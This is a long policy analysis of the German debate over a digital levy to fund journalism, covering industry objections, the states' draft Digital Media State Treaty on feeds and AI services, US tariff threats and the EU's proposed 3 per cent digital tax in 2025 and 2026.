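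Firm C is a difficult case for Schweitzer, who wanted Chinese companies to pay as well. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek let anyone download their models for free. If a German company runs such a model on its own servers, the developer has no German revenue and may not know about it. A charge per user would not reach the developer either, because the users are customers of the German company. Parliament could charge the German company instead, but then the levy would fall on a domestic business, quite possibly a start-up of the kind the Bundesrat wanted to exempt.

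A levy on subscriptions might even help the free model a little, because it would raise the price of firm B's chatbot and leave firm C's at zero.

Among Chinese-owned companies, an advertising levy would most obviously reach TikTok, which MeinBezirk names as one of the platforms that Austria's tax affects. TikTok competes with publishers for advertising and attention, so it fits the complaint about power over opinion, but it is a poor example of an AI system that gives away newspaper articles. If the levy also covered online marketplaces, it would reach Chinese shopping sites such as Temu and AliExpress, which have even less to do with journalism.

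### The industry's objections

Bitkom and the BVDW both reject a levy, and their strongest argument concerns its effect on advertisers. Bitkom argued in November 2025 that any extra charge on digital services leads to higher prices, and said that small and medium-sized businesses rely on online advertising to find customers. The BVDW also pointed to start-ups, which often have no money to spare when marketing becomes more expensive.

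At 5 per cent, the cost to any one advertiser would be modest. If the bakery from the earlier example had to bear the full surcharge on €1,000 of monthly advertising, it would pay an extra €50 a month, or €100 at Weimer's 10 per cent rate. A start-up that spends €1 million a year on Google would notice the surcharge more, at €50,000 or €100,000 a year. BVDW concedes that the size of the effect depends on the market and the design of the levy, a more careful position than Bitkom's claim that every charge raises prices.

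Trautvetter replies that a surcharge would mainly affect large advertisers of consumer goods, such as Procter & Gamble, Rewe and Lidl, and that shoppers could switch to cheaper, less advertised products. His figures only partly support this. Procter & Gamble accounted for 5.2 per cent of German advertising spending in May 2025, but the ten largest advertisers made up only about 16 per cent. Many of the companies that spent the rest are presumably much smaller.

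His better argument is that higher prices on Google and Facebook would make advertising with publishers and smaller platforms more attractive, which is what the levy's supporters want. This could help a regional newspaper that sells space to local car dealers. Newspapers would gain less from higher prices for search ads, because a plumber can't easily use a newspaper to reach people with a burst pipe.

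This argument partly conflicts with the complaint about low taxes. If Google passes the levy on in full, publishers' advertising becomes relatively cheaper, but Google's own tax burden hardly changes. If Google absorbs the levy, it pays more tax, but publishers gain no price advantage. Google could also pass on part of the levy and absorb the rest, but supporters can't count both benefits in full. Opponents have a similar problem, because platforms that could pass on every euro without losing customers would have little reason to care about a levy.

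Bitkom also doubts that lawmakers can separate "digital" business from the rest, and cites a 2015 report in which the OECD called this difficult, if not impossible. The objection is weak against an Austrian-style tax, because Austria has to identify only online advertising and has done so since 2020, with rising revenue. It is much stronger against a levy on all digital revenue. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether a carmaker that charges drivers a monthly fee for navigation should pay the levy.

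Both the BVDW and Trautvetter favor an international agreement on taxing profits as the long-term remedy. Trautvetter estimates that a tax on the excess profits of very large companies could bring Germany up to €20 billion a year, many times what a levy would. Governments agreed in 2021 to share out the right to tax such profits, but had not put this into effect when he wrote in July 2025. He therefore wants a levy in the meantime, partly to put pressure on the negotiations. The BVDW fears that national taxes would make an agreement harder to reach.

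Media and digital industry associations disagree about the levy itself, but some on both sides worry that domestic media could end up paying it. The BDZV wants the largest platforms to pay, and Austria's private broadcasters' association, the Verband Österreichischer Privatsender, wants its country's rate raised from 5 per cent to between 10 and 15. The Austrian association also wants higher thresholds or some similar protection, so that domestic media don't become liable for the tax as they move their business online. In Germany, the BVDW warns that a broadly written levy could cover media companies.

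With Austria's thresholds, German media companies could owe the levy from the first day. Axel Springer and Bertelsmann, which controls RTL, each have well over €750 million of revenue worldwide, and both probably earn more than €25 million a year from online advertising in Germany. To exempt the largest German publishers and broadcasters, parliament would have to set the German threshold far higher than Austria's, but low enough to still cover TikTok.

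## The states after the change of government in Mainz (March to December 2026)

Schweitzer lost the state election in March 2026 and left office in May. The premiers do not appear to have published a levy proposal by early December. The states were working instead on a draft treaty that would require large platforms to show journalism in their feeds and carry links to it free of charge. Published accounts of the draft mention no duty to pay publishers.

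### The election and the new chair

Rhineland-Palatinate voted on 22 March. The CDU won 31.0 per cent and Schweitzer's SPD 25.9 per cent, its worst result in the state. The result ended 35 years of SPD-led government, according to *Change in government in Rhineland-Palatinate* (2026), a dpa news agency report. The CDU's candidate, Gordon Schnieder, had campaigned on education, health and the economy, so voters were hardly judging the levy.

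That evening Schweitzer told the broadcaster ARD that he would stay on as premier until the handover but, as he had said before the election, would not join a CDU-led cabinet. The quotations are in osna.fm's *Schröter Declines to Join CDU‑Led Cabinet in Rheinland‑Pfalz*, whose headline misnames him.

The CDU had 39 of the 105 seats and the SPD 32, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal returning officer. The two parties formed a coalition, and on 18 May the parliament elected Schnieder premier with 63 votes, eight fewer than the coalition's 71 seats. Schweitzer returned to leading the SPD's parliamentary group, as he had from 2014 to 2021, according to osna.fm's *Schnieder Named New Prime Minister of Rhineland-Palatinate in CDU-SPD Coalition Government*. He kept some influence because Schnieder has no majority without the SPD. But less than four months after his interview, he no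 longer chaired the Broadcasting Commission.

The chair belongs to the state, so it passed to Schnieder's government. Rhineland-Palatinate still held it in November, when its state chancellery was answering reporters' questions about the new treaty. Schnieder does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports the levy. His membership in the CDU does not indicate his position, because the party includes both Daniel Günther and Nathanael Liminski, two of the levy's main advocates in the states, and Katherina Reiche, the federal economics minister, who spoke against it.

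### What the premiers adopted in June

Schweitzer had wanted the premiers' conference to produce a proposal in 2026. On 25 June, five weeks after he left office, the premiers adopted the first part of the Digital Media State Treaty, but it mostly adapts German rules to EU law. It covers media ownership data, political advertising and supervision under the EU's AI Act. It also gives the state media authorities a legal basis for KIVI, their AI tool for finding unlawful content online. Platforms would have to give KIVI access where this is technically and economically reasonable.

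Under the treaty's clause on the AI Act, the state media authorities would supervise media companies that use AI systems for journalism or advertising. The clause does not cover AI companies that use journalism, which were the subject of Schweitzer's complaint.

Schleswig-Holstein's government described the treaty to its parliament in *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, 2026). The document's summary of the main provisions does not include a levy, although that government had initiated the Bundesrat's request for one less than ten months earlier. The premiers also postponed changes to media concentration law, the field from which Liminski had taken his model for a levy.

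No proposal appeared, probably in part because the state governments had already asked the federal government for a bill through the Bundesrat in December 2025. But the federal government had promised only to examine a levy, so neither it nor the states were committed to meeting Schweitzer's deadline.

### One item in five

In the autumn, the Broadcasting Commission invited comments on the draft of the Digital Media State Treaty, Part 2. Volker Nünning described its rules for feeds in *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026), published in Menschen Machen Medien by the media union ver.di. A feed is the stream of posts, videos or articles that an algorithm picks for each user, as on Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or Google Discover.

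The states argue that these algorithms favour lurid and emotional content. They also object that some platforms restrict links to outside websites, which reduces visits to news organisations' sites and therefore their income. Under the draft, platforms would always have to allow links to journalistic websites free of charge, including links to paywalled articles. They could not make a post harder to find because it contained such a link. A campaign called Save Social wants the rule to cover everyone's links, including those of clubs, artists and private individuals.

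The draft would also require at least one recommendation in five to come from a provider with "public value" status, though the states have not agreed on the exact share. German media law gives this status to services that contribute especially to diversity. It already entitles them to a prominent place on smart TVs, and the states want to extend the idea to feeds. They have not decided whether the recommended items must also concern matters that shape public opinion. Without that condition, a quiz show clip could count towards the quota just like a report on the council budget.

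A provider would apply to a state media authority for the status. The authority would look at spending on news, documentaries, regional and local information, editorial staff and accessibility. Public broadcasters would have the status automatically. RTL and Sat.1 would too, because they must carry regional programmes. The states are still discussing whether to give it automatically to online newspapers and magazines that accept the press council's code and complaints procedure.

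Jan Christopher Kalbhenn, a media law scholar, told Nünning that the criteria were quantitative and involved no political judgement, so a right-wing outlet could qualify if it met them. The media lawyer Jörg Frederik Ferreau agreed that the status must not depend on an outlet's politics, but objected to awarding it automatically. A newspaper that accepts the press code does not necessarily spend more on local reporting, nor does a public channel that specialises in entertainment. Ferreau thinks the authorities should examine such cases individually, because otherwise the treaty could breach the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment.

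Both points would matter to a local newspaper. Someone who scrolls past 200 recommendations a day would see at least 40 from providers with the status. But the quota reportedly applies to all these providers together, so a platform might fill most of the 40 places with clips from national broadcasters. A newspaper also earns little from appearing in a feed unless people follow the link, see an advertisement or subscribe.

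Users could override the quota by favouring or hiding particular sources, and the chancellery in Mainz confirmed that they could switch off the automatic display altogether. This makes the rule easier to defend, since nobody would have to see news against their will. It also means people who avoid the news could keep avoiding it, though many users probably never change their settings.

It is less clear whether the quota would apply to search engines. In September, ver.di described it as covering every fifth search result and every fifth item in a feed, but Nünning's account of the consultation draft in November mentions only recommendation systems. This matters for the dispute over AI answers because Google's AI Overviews appear in search. Even if the quota covered search results, Google might meet it with links below an AI Overview, where fewer people click.

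### Dominant platforms and AI providers

In January, Liminski had suggested either structural limits on platforms or a levy based on their reach. The draft takes up structural limits. According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), the states want to replace concentration rules written for television with rules for the whole opinion market, including radio, the press, online media, platforms and AI providers.

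The current test for dominant power over opinion is a broadcaster's share of television viewing. The draft would instead use a company's revenue in Germany from advertising and distribution, with a provisional threshold of €4 billion. The law would presume that a company above the threshold is dominant, though the company could try to disprove this. A finding of dominance could lead to the remedies that ver.di welcomed, such as opening a platform's advertising sales or content distribution to third parties.

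Using revenue avoids the problem of comparing a ten-second search with an hour of television, but few AI companies would reach the €4 billion threshold. If a chatbot's only income in Germany came from subscriptions at €20 a month, and these counted as distribution revenue, it would need about 16.7 million subscribers, roughly a fifth of the population. A free chatbot could have as many users and stay below the threshold. Google is much more likely to exceed it because of its advertising revenue.

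Even for Google, the rule's effect depends on which revenue the states count. Nünning reports that the draft also refers to revenue earned with journalistic services. If the states meant to count only that revenue, they would exclude most of Google's advertising income, since much of it comes from searches for products and services. The rule would then affect large publishers and broadcasters more than the platforms it is supposed to restrain.

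Companies that contribute to diversity could deduct a percentage of their revenue. Carrying regional programmes on television would earn a deduction. Giving airtime to independent producers would halve the revenue counted, so a broadcaster with €6 billion would count as having €3 billion and fall below the threshold. Making public value services easy to find would also earn a deduction. If platforms could claim this deduction for meeting the quota in their feeds, they would be rewarded for obeying another part of the same treaty.

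Georgios Gounalakis chairs the KEK, the commission that currently decides whether a media company is too powerful. He considers revenue too narrow a test and says authorities should also consider factors such as how a service is distributed and whom it targets. He points out that the Constitutional Court requires lawmakers to prevent dominance before it arises, and he finds nothing in the draft that would let regulators step in early. This objection is serious for AI answers because many people may already depend on a chatbot for their news by the time the company behind it earns €4 billion a year in Germany.

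Gounalakis has an interest in the outcome, because the states want to turn the KEK into an advisory council. The council would calculate the relevant revenue, and the directors of the state media authorities, or small panels set up by the authorities, would make the final decision. He argues that this would weaken the influence of independent experts without speeding anything up. The chancellery in Mainz replies that the council's expertise would still inform each case. Ferreau sees no threat to the regulators' independence. He notes that the premiers appoint the KEK's experts, while the media authorities' governing bodies elect the directors, so the directors are arguably more independent of the state.

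### AI information systems and local media

taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported in September that the states also want to regulate AI services as providers of information. State officials had suggested several duties for such services in October 2025, such as naming sources and checking answers. Public discussion of the draft has focused far more on feeds and concentration law than on which of these duties the states have kept.

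The state media authorities see a more basic gap in existing law, which distinguishes broadly between those who publish content and intermediaries that help people find it. An AI answer does some of both. Die Medienanstalten (2026) recommended considering a separate legal category for AI-generated content. They asked who is liable for text that no human wrote, and how an intermediary's duties of transparency and non-discrimination apply to a service such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

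Suppose Google's AI answer about a town draws on the regional daily but does not use a smaller local site. A regulator can check whether a search engine ranked the site unfairly in a list of links, but it would first have to define fair treatment for a generated answer, because an answer of four sentences cannot use every source. A duty to name sources is easier to enforce, but the Pew study of Google users showed that very few people click on them.

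According to ver.di, Part 2 is also supposed to support local and regional media. The measures reported so far mainly affect visibility and costs. Spending on local information would help a provider gain public value status, and television companies would get their revenue deduction for carrying regional programmes. The states have also been reviewing advertising restrictions. In its comments on the key points, *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten des Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrags (Teil 2)* (BVDW, 2026), the digital industry association BVDW welcomed the states' intention to avoid new restrictions. Looser rules could help a local radio station sell more advertising, but could also let larger competitors take some of its customers.

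None of this replaces a fund, because a town without a newsroom has no local articles for a platform to show, however high the quota.

### No reported duty to pay

Neither Nünning's articles on the draft nor the statements by ver.di, VAUNET and Bitkom report a levy or a right to payment for AI use. The only pricing rule in the published accounts would require platforms to allow links "free of charge", which would stop them from charging publishers but would not make them pay. These accounts do not cover every clause, so the draft could still contain a levy or a right to payment, but supporters and opponents of a levy would both have had good reason to publicise it.

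The states do not appear to have given a public reason. The most likely one is that they lack the power to create the main payment right they want. When the Rundfunkkommission asked federal and EU lawmakers for such a right in December 2025, it noted that its suggestions were also among the key points for Part 2. It welcomed a working group on AI and copyright set up by the states' justice ministers. The states thus still wanted payment for use, but mostly looked to other lawmakers to enact it.

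That explanation fits copyright better than it fits a levy like Liminski's, which would rest on the states' own media law. The more likely obstacle to such a levy is the Constitutional Court's test for special levies, since the states would have to show that platforms benefit from the spending. The states may also have preferred not to add a second dispute about money to a treaty that already needs 16 approvals.

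At an event in Düsseldorf, Liminski still complained that three large technology companies were taking 50 per cent of advertising budgets, and said that economic independence was the best guarantee of editorial independence, according to *Liminski* (Knauth, 2026), a 1 October report based on dpa material. But the measure he promoted there was the new concentration law.

### Responses to the draft

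On 18 September, VAUNET, the private broadcasters' association, welcomed what it knew of the plans and called them an important impetus for the future of private media. Its members have a good deal to gain, since RTL and Sat.1 would get public value status without applying and broadcasters could reduce the revenue that counts against them. Its approval is therefore not evidence that the draft would do much for small local publishers.

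Ver.di also supported the draft. Christoph Schmitz-Dethlefsen, who is responsible for media on its national executive, said the states were proposing tools the digital sector had long needed for breaking up monopolies. He also thought more visibility could make journalism easier to finance. His main doubt was about enforcement, Menschen Machen Medien reported. He said authorities seldom enforce the existing rules for platforms, and proceedings against companies as rich as Google and Meta take years.

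Bitkom, which had opposed a levy, was less critical of the treaty. In a statement on 20 November, its managing director, Rohleder, called adapting the Media State Treaty to the digital world "overdue" (Bitkom 2026). He endorsed reform in general but did not commit the association to any of the specific rules.

In the same month, the Leibniz Institute for Media Research published an expert opinion, *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf der Rundfunkkommission für einen Digitalen Medien-Staatsvertrag Teil 2* (Schulz, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026).

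The BVDW had made the most detailed legal criticism from industry in its May comments on the key points. The association argued that many of the proposed duties for platforms and AI services were in areas that EU law already regulates, and that others were outside the states' powers. It cited the EU's country-of-origin rule for online services, which it later also used to argue against a levy, and the EU Court of Justice's 2024 judgment on Airbnb and Amazon. It accepted clearer criteria for public value but wanted to keep the list of privileged services short.

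This objection is a bigger problem for the feed quota than it would be for a tax, because the rule does not cover taxes. The states could argue that they are protecting media diversity, which EU law largely leaves to member countries. They would still have to explain why a duty covering a whole class of foreign platforms differs from the Austrian rules that the court rejected in 2023. Kalbhenn thought the states should certainly try out the quota, because platforms were gaining more and more power over public opinion.

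### From draft to law

The Broadcasting Commission first has to review the responses and settle the open points, including the quota, the €4 billion threshold and the status of online newspapers. If it added a levy at this stage, it would also have to work out who pays, on what basis and for whose benefit, and would probably need to consult again. The premiers then have to adopt the text and inform their parliaments. Since the draft contains rules aimed at online services, the states will almost certainly have to notify the European Commission and wait for its reply before finalising the text. After that, all 16 premiers must sign and all 16 parliaments must approve it.

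Liminski said in the autumn that all the states would go along with the plans. Schmitz-Dethlefsen was less sure, because it was unclear in September who would govern Saxony-Anhalt, and governments led by the far-right AfD might have to decide on rules for platforms. Saxony-Anhalt alone had blocked a treaty in 2020.

If Part 2 moved at the same speed as the less contentious Part 1, it would become law towards the end of 2028. Public consultation on Part 1 began on 23 June 2025, according to a notice to Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus. The premiers adopted the text a year later, intend to sign it by January 2027 and want it to take effect on 1 August 2027, just over 25 months after the consultation began.

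## Washington, Berlin and Brussels: from tariff threats to an EU tax plan (2025 to December 2026)

By early December 2026 the German government had published neither a bill for a digital levy nor an outline of one. It had been wary of American tariffs, and the CDU/CSU also considered a national digital tax unconstitutional. In late November, European Council President António Costa proposed a 3 per cent digital tax for the whole EU, and Germany reportedly dropped its longstanding opposition to the idea. But the revenue would go into the EU's budget, and publishers would have no claim to it.

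### How the United States can retaliate

The main legal tool, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, allows the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of American trade policy, to investigate foreign laws and practices that break a trade agreement or unfairly burden American commerce. Commerce here includes services and investment, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), so the law covers a foreign tax on advertising sales.

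The Trade Representative asks the foreign government for talks, invites comments from companies and normally has to decide within a year. If the decision goes against the foreign government, the United States can impose tariffs on any of that country's goods. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist, told 冯 that exporters with no connection to technology may therefore suffer most.

France was the first country that the US Trade Representative investigated over a digital tax. The investigation opened in July 2019 and concluded that December that the French tax discriminated against American companies. Part of the evidence was that French politicians had called it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. German politicians have made remarks that could serve as similar evidence. Weimer spoke of "American and Chinese monopolists", and Schweitzer wanted US and Chinese companies to pay.

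In 2020 the United States announced 25 per cent tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods a year, mostly cosmetics and handbags, but suspended them before they took effect. In June 2021 it announced and immediately suspended similar tariffs on goods from six other countries, including Austria and Britain. It never collected any of these tariffs, because governments agreed that autumn to replace digital taxes with worldwide rules on taxing profits. Those rules have still not taken effect.

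American officials had chosen the amounts so that the tariffs would raise roughly what the taxes cost American companies. By that standard, a German levy that raised €1 billion would lead to a 25 per cent tariff on €4 billion of goods. Germany sold goods worth about €161 billion to the United States in 2024, so the tariff would cover around 2.5 per cent of them. It could badly hurt the targeted industries but would have little effect on the German economy as a whole.

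### Trump's threats since 2025

President Trump's threats since his return to office have gone well beyond that standard:

| Date | Target | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Countries with digital taxes, including Austria, Britain and France | New Section 301 investigations and tariffs, without a rate |
| 27 June 2025 | Canada | An end to trade talks and a new tariff, without a rate |
| 25 August 2025 | All countries with digital taxes or rules for platforms | "Substantial" extra tariffs and limits on exports of American chips |
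| 15 June 2026 | France | 100 per cent on French wine |
| June 2026 | EU countries planning new digital taxes | 100 per cent on their exports to the United States |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU | A Section 301 investigation and high tariffs, without a rate |

The second threat of June 2026 matters most for Germany. According to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*, Trump aimed it at governments planning digital services taxes, not only at those already collecting them. Germany might well have counted as planning one, since its coalition agreement promised to examine a levy. A 100 per cent tariff on all German goods would put €161 billion of exports at risk, while the levy would raise €1 billion or €2 billion.

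The July threat came the day after the European Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers, and had nothing to do with a tax. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The German government could therefore give up its levy and still face tariffs over Europe's treatment of Google.

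That same week the Trade Representative used Section 301 to impose tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on dozens of countries, officially because of forced labour. The new tariffs replaced a worldwide import tariff that was about to expire. Trump's threats became more credible because he had shown he was willing to use the law on a very large scale and for purposes far from its usual ones.

Some governments gave way to US pressure. India abolished its 6 per cent charge on online advertising in April 2025, before trade talks with Washington, and New Zealand dropped a draft law in May. Canada withdrew its 3 per cent tax on 29 June 2025, two days after Trump broke off negotiations and one day before the first payments were due. Talks resumed, but Trump broke them off again in October over a Canadian television advertisement.

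Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria kept their taxes. Germany, by contrast, would be introducing a new tax while Trump is threatening any country that does so. It also sells more to the United States than any other EU country.

### Do digital taxes single out American companies?

The American complaint is that these taxes fall hardest on US companies, although the rules treat all nationalities alike. *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, makes the same argument about the new EU plan. In June a European Commission spokesperson replied to Trump that such taxes apply to all large companies.

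A German levy could be lawful under EU law and still count as discriminatory under American law. In the Hungarian cases of 2020, the EU Court of Justice accepted a tax that foreign companies mostly paid, because it considered turnover a neutral criterion. In the French case, the US Trade Representative looked at who would pay and what politicians had said they wanted.

In its December 2025 request, the Bundesrat described the payers by size and by their use of media content, which would be easier to defend in Washington than Schweitzer's list of nationalities. But a tax on online advertising would still fall mainly on Google and Meta, however carefully lawmakers drafted it, while a tax on all advertising would also apply to German broadcasters and newspapers.

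CCIA also argues that European sellers, app developers and advertisers end up paying for national digital taxes. The complaint that such a tax targets American companies becomes weaker as these European businesses bear more of its cost.

### The levy in Berlin in 2026

Weimer had wanted a law in 2026. In June the CDU/CSU members of the Bundestag's finance committee said that the coalition would discuss the levy once he presented the results of his examination. The Left party replied that it was pitiful for the coalition to keep pointing to a levy that had no bill or outline.

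Almost six months later the examination was still going on. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* quotes a spokeswoman for Weimer, who said in early December that she could not give details of a levy because of the "ongoing examination" and talks within the government. The coalition parties had agreed to look into a levy about 20 months earlier.

Neither Chancellor Merz nor Finance Minister Klingbeil had pushed Weimer's plan forward. Merz's known objection was that it risked a dispute with Washington. Klingbeil had preferred a minimum tax on profits. According to the Greens' motion for a digital tax, governments at the OECD have since effectively exempted US groups from that tax. The minimum tax would therefore largely miss the companies that the levy's supporters most want to charge.

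### The Greens' motion 21/5287

The Greens wanted the Bundestag to act without waiting for Weimer. Their motion, printed paper 21/5287, calls for a 10 per cent tax on large companies' digital revenue in Germany, including revenue from app stores and cloud services. The Bundestag referred the motion to its committees on 15 April 2026 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses*, 2026).

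The Greens would spend the revenue from taxing online advertising on media, culture and media literacy, and leave the rest for other purposes. At 10 per cent, the tax on advertising might raise between €1.4 billion and €2.6 billion a year, judging by the size of the German advertising market and by Austria's receipts. The tax would lapse once a European or international solution took effect, so the motion would fund media only until then. In the long run, the Greens want a European tax to become a source of revenue for the EU budget.

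The finance committee recommended on 24 June that the Bundestag reject the motion. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against it, and the Greens and the Left voted for it. Five other committees split the same way that day.

The CDU/CSU's main objections were legal. Its members argued that a digital tax could fit the list of taxes in Article 106 of the Basic Law only as a tax on transactions, and that EU law forbids another such tax alongside value-added tax. The nuclear fuel judgment gives the first argument some support, but the Court of Justice's ruling on Hungary's telecommunications tax weakens the second.

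The CDU/CSU also said the coalition's own plan was a levy, not a tax, because the money would have a fixed purpose. But parliament can earmark a tax too, so a fixed purpose alone doesn't show that the plan is a levy.

In committee, the Greens argued that a levy would be much harder to introduce than their tax, which lawmakers could impose on profits under corporation tax law. Taxing profits might solve the problem with Article 106, but the tax proposed in the motion is on revenue.

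The SPD's members called the aim understandable but warned against rushing. They wanted a precisely designed tax, limited to very large companies with considerable market power and coordinated with other countries. Five months earlier, the party's presidium had said it wanted to implement a tax on large platforms. The SPD's vote is weak evidence of its convictions, because German coalition parties almost never support an opposition motion. Its call for international coordination is better evidence, since Schweitzer and Weimer had both wanted Germany to act first.

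The AfD accepted the CDU/CSU's legal arguments and added that Germany, as a large exporter, would lose more from retaliation than it gained from the tax. The Left wanted to go further than the Greens by lowering the threshold from €750 million of worldwide revenue to €250 million. This would cover more medium-sized European companies, so the levy would look less like a tax on American firms.

The Greens' motion also addresses low taxation more directly, by calling for the return of the licence barrier (*Lizenzschranke*), a rule that limited how far a company could reduce its German profit by paying licence fees to a related company in a low-tax country. Parliament had abolished the rule, and the CDU/CSU defended this by saying that the minimum tax made the rule unnecessary. The coalition has nevertheless promised to check whether the abolition causes problems. Restoring the rule would raise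 tax on shifted profits without a new tax on revenue, but it would give publishers nothing.

### A duty on streaming services that is not a levy

Weimer's bill requiring streaming services to invest in film and television production got further than the digital levy, and the cabinet adopted it in May 2026. The two plans are easy to confuse, and the headline of the Bundestag's *Investitionsabgabe für Streamingdienste und TV-Sender* (2026) uses the word *Abgabe*, or levy, for the streaming plan.

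Under the bill, larger streaming services aimed at the German market would have to invest 8 per cent of their annual net revenue in European productions. They would choose the productions and could show them to their subscribers, whereas companies paying a digital levy would get no programme in return. The duty would probably apply to 11 services, according to *EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg* (Rudl, 2026). It would not apply to search engines or chatbots, and newspapers would receive none of the money.

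France has required streaming services to invest at least 20 per cent of their French revenue since 2021, and the European Commission does not reject such obligations in principle. But in September the Commission told the German government that its bill seemed designed more to strengthen production in Germany than to protect cultural diversity and media pluralism. It also wanted better evidence for the size of the obligation and clearer reasons for the exemptions.

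These objections would matter for a digital levy too. The coalition agreement says the proceeds should benefit Germany as a location for media, which is close to the aim the Commission criticised. The government could present the levy as protecting diversity instead, but it would still need an economic purpose to give the federal parliament authority. The film levy has met both requirements, so a digital levy might too if lawmakers drafted its purpose and spending rules with both in mind.

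### Costa's proposal of 21 November

The EU's next long-term budget runs from 2028 to 2034, and the member states must agree on it unanimously. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion and several new sources of revenue. One of these, known as CORE, was a flat annual payment by larger companies in every industry. European businesses and the German government opposed CORE.

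The European Parliament was more interested in charging digital companies. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU long-term budget* reported that members of the Parliament had suggested a digital levy as a substitute if governments dropped one of the Commission's ideas. National governments did not take this up at first. eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget* reported that a draft of 11 June 2026 by Cyprus, which then chaired their talks, did not include the levy.

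Costa revived the tax on 21 November, five days before a special summit in Brussels. His compromise proposal, Council document ST 15692/2026, cut about €204 billion from the Commission's budget and replaced CORE with a tax much like the one the Commission had proposed in 2018. Companies would pay 3 per cent of their net revenue from online advertising, data about users and intermediation, which means connecting people who want to trade, as an online marketplace does. The tax would apply to companies with more than €750 million of worldwide revenue and at least €50 million from these digital services in the EU.

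Costa expected the tax to raise about €5 billion a year, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue EU-Digitalsteuer soll Streit um Haushalt entschärfen* (2026). Stanciuc reported an internal Commission estimate of €5.9 billion. The proposal contains no separate figure for the tax, as EconoTimes reported in *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). At €5 billion a year, the tax would raise €35 billion over seven years, about 2 per cent of the spending Costa proposed.

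As in 2018, the list does not include revenue from chatbot subscriptions, although some of the largest technology companies have changed their business a good deal since then.

### Germany's reported change of mind

Shortly before the summit, Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the German government, which had long helped hold back the tax, was now open to it. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* repeats this report cautiously. Weimer's office said only that the government had noted the EU proposals and would examine them with an open mind.

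The report is plausible because Costa's plan solved a problem for Berlin. CORE would have charged many German companies, while American companies would pay most of a digital tax. Trump also looked weaker after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Siegfried Mureșan, a Romanian member of the European Parliament's budget team, said this had made trade threats less likely.

That may be too optimistic. The president can use Section 301 without a vote in Congress, so Trump kept that power after losing the midterms. An EU-wide tax would at least spread the risk, because Washington could not single out Germany for introducing it. Washington could still target products that one country depends on, as Trump did with French wine.

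The summit failed for other reasons. Merz thought the budget was still too large after Costa's cuts, and six other governments agreed. France and Italy wanted to protect money for farmers and poorer regions, and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, said the leaders were "light years" from an agreement. Costa had planned a two-day meeting but ended it shortly after midnight on the first day.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Rudl wrote that Merz wrecked the summit and left early. ZDFheute's *EU-Sondergipfel abgebrochen* (2026) reported Merz as saying that the leaders had agreed not to continue on Friday. In both accounts, the leaders were divided over the size of the budget and how to spend it, but the digital tax still had fairly good prospects after the meeting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026), Commission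 President Ursula von der Leyen said that the tax had gathered "broad support".

An EU tax needs the support of every member government. On 2 December Ireland vowed to oppose the plan, according to Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026). Its EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, said it would be "self-defeating" to damage businesses' ability to compete and employ people. Ireland also opposed the 2018 version, and its veto would again be enough to block the tax. This time, though, the tax is part of a much larger budget negotiation, so the other governments could offer Ireland concessions elsewhere in the budget.

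The leaders were due to return to the budget shortly before Christmas. Even if they accept the tax then, they will only have agreed to further work on it, because Costa's text calls for the Commission and the Council to resume work on a directive, the EU law that would define the tax, and to reach agreement in 2027 if possible. All member states must approve that directive. They must also unanimously adopt a separate decision that makes the tax a source of EU revenue, and each must then ratify that decision at home.

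### What the EU tax would mean for German media

A European tax of this kind would make large technology companies pay more tax in Europe, which is one of Schweitzer's aims. It would not advance his main aim, because the money would go into the general EU budget, which pays for everything from farm subsidies to defence.

Some publishers might have to pay the EU tax themselves. CCIA points out that it would apply to European media groups that depend on advertising. For example, a German publisher with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and €200 million a year from taxable online advertising in the EU would owe €6 million. Under a German levy, it might get some of that back as funding.

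Germany could add its own levy. According to Stanciuc, Costa's plan would not stop governments from doing so, although the directive could still change this. If Germany did, Google would owe 3 per cent to the EU and, at Weimer's rate, another 10 per cent to Germany on the same advertising revenue. Advertisers would have more reason to complain about higher prices, and Trump would have a second tax to retaliate against.

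The EU tax might also be easier to reconcile with the Basic Law than a German one. Article 106 includes charges levied within the framework of the European Communities, as the EU was called when parliament wrote the clause. A digital tax based on an EU directive would probably count as such a charge, so the CDU/CSU could support it without abandoning its objection to a national tax. But that argument would not apply to an additional German levy for media.

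Under Costa's plan, the EU tax would not leave Germany any spare money for the media. It would limit the increase in member states' contributions to the EU budget, but the average would still rise slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82 per cent of national income. Germany pays roughly a quarter of these contributions. If the EU instead used the whole €5 billion from the tax to reduce them, the federal government would save around €1.25 billion a year, and the Bundestag could spend some of that on journalism.
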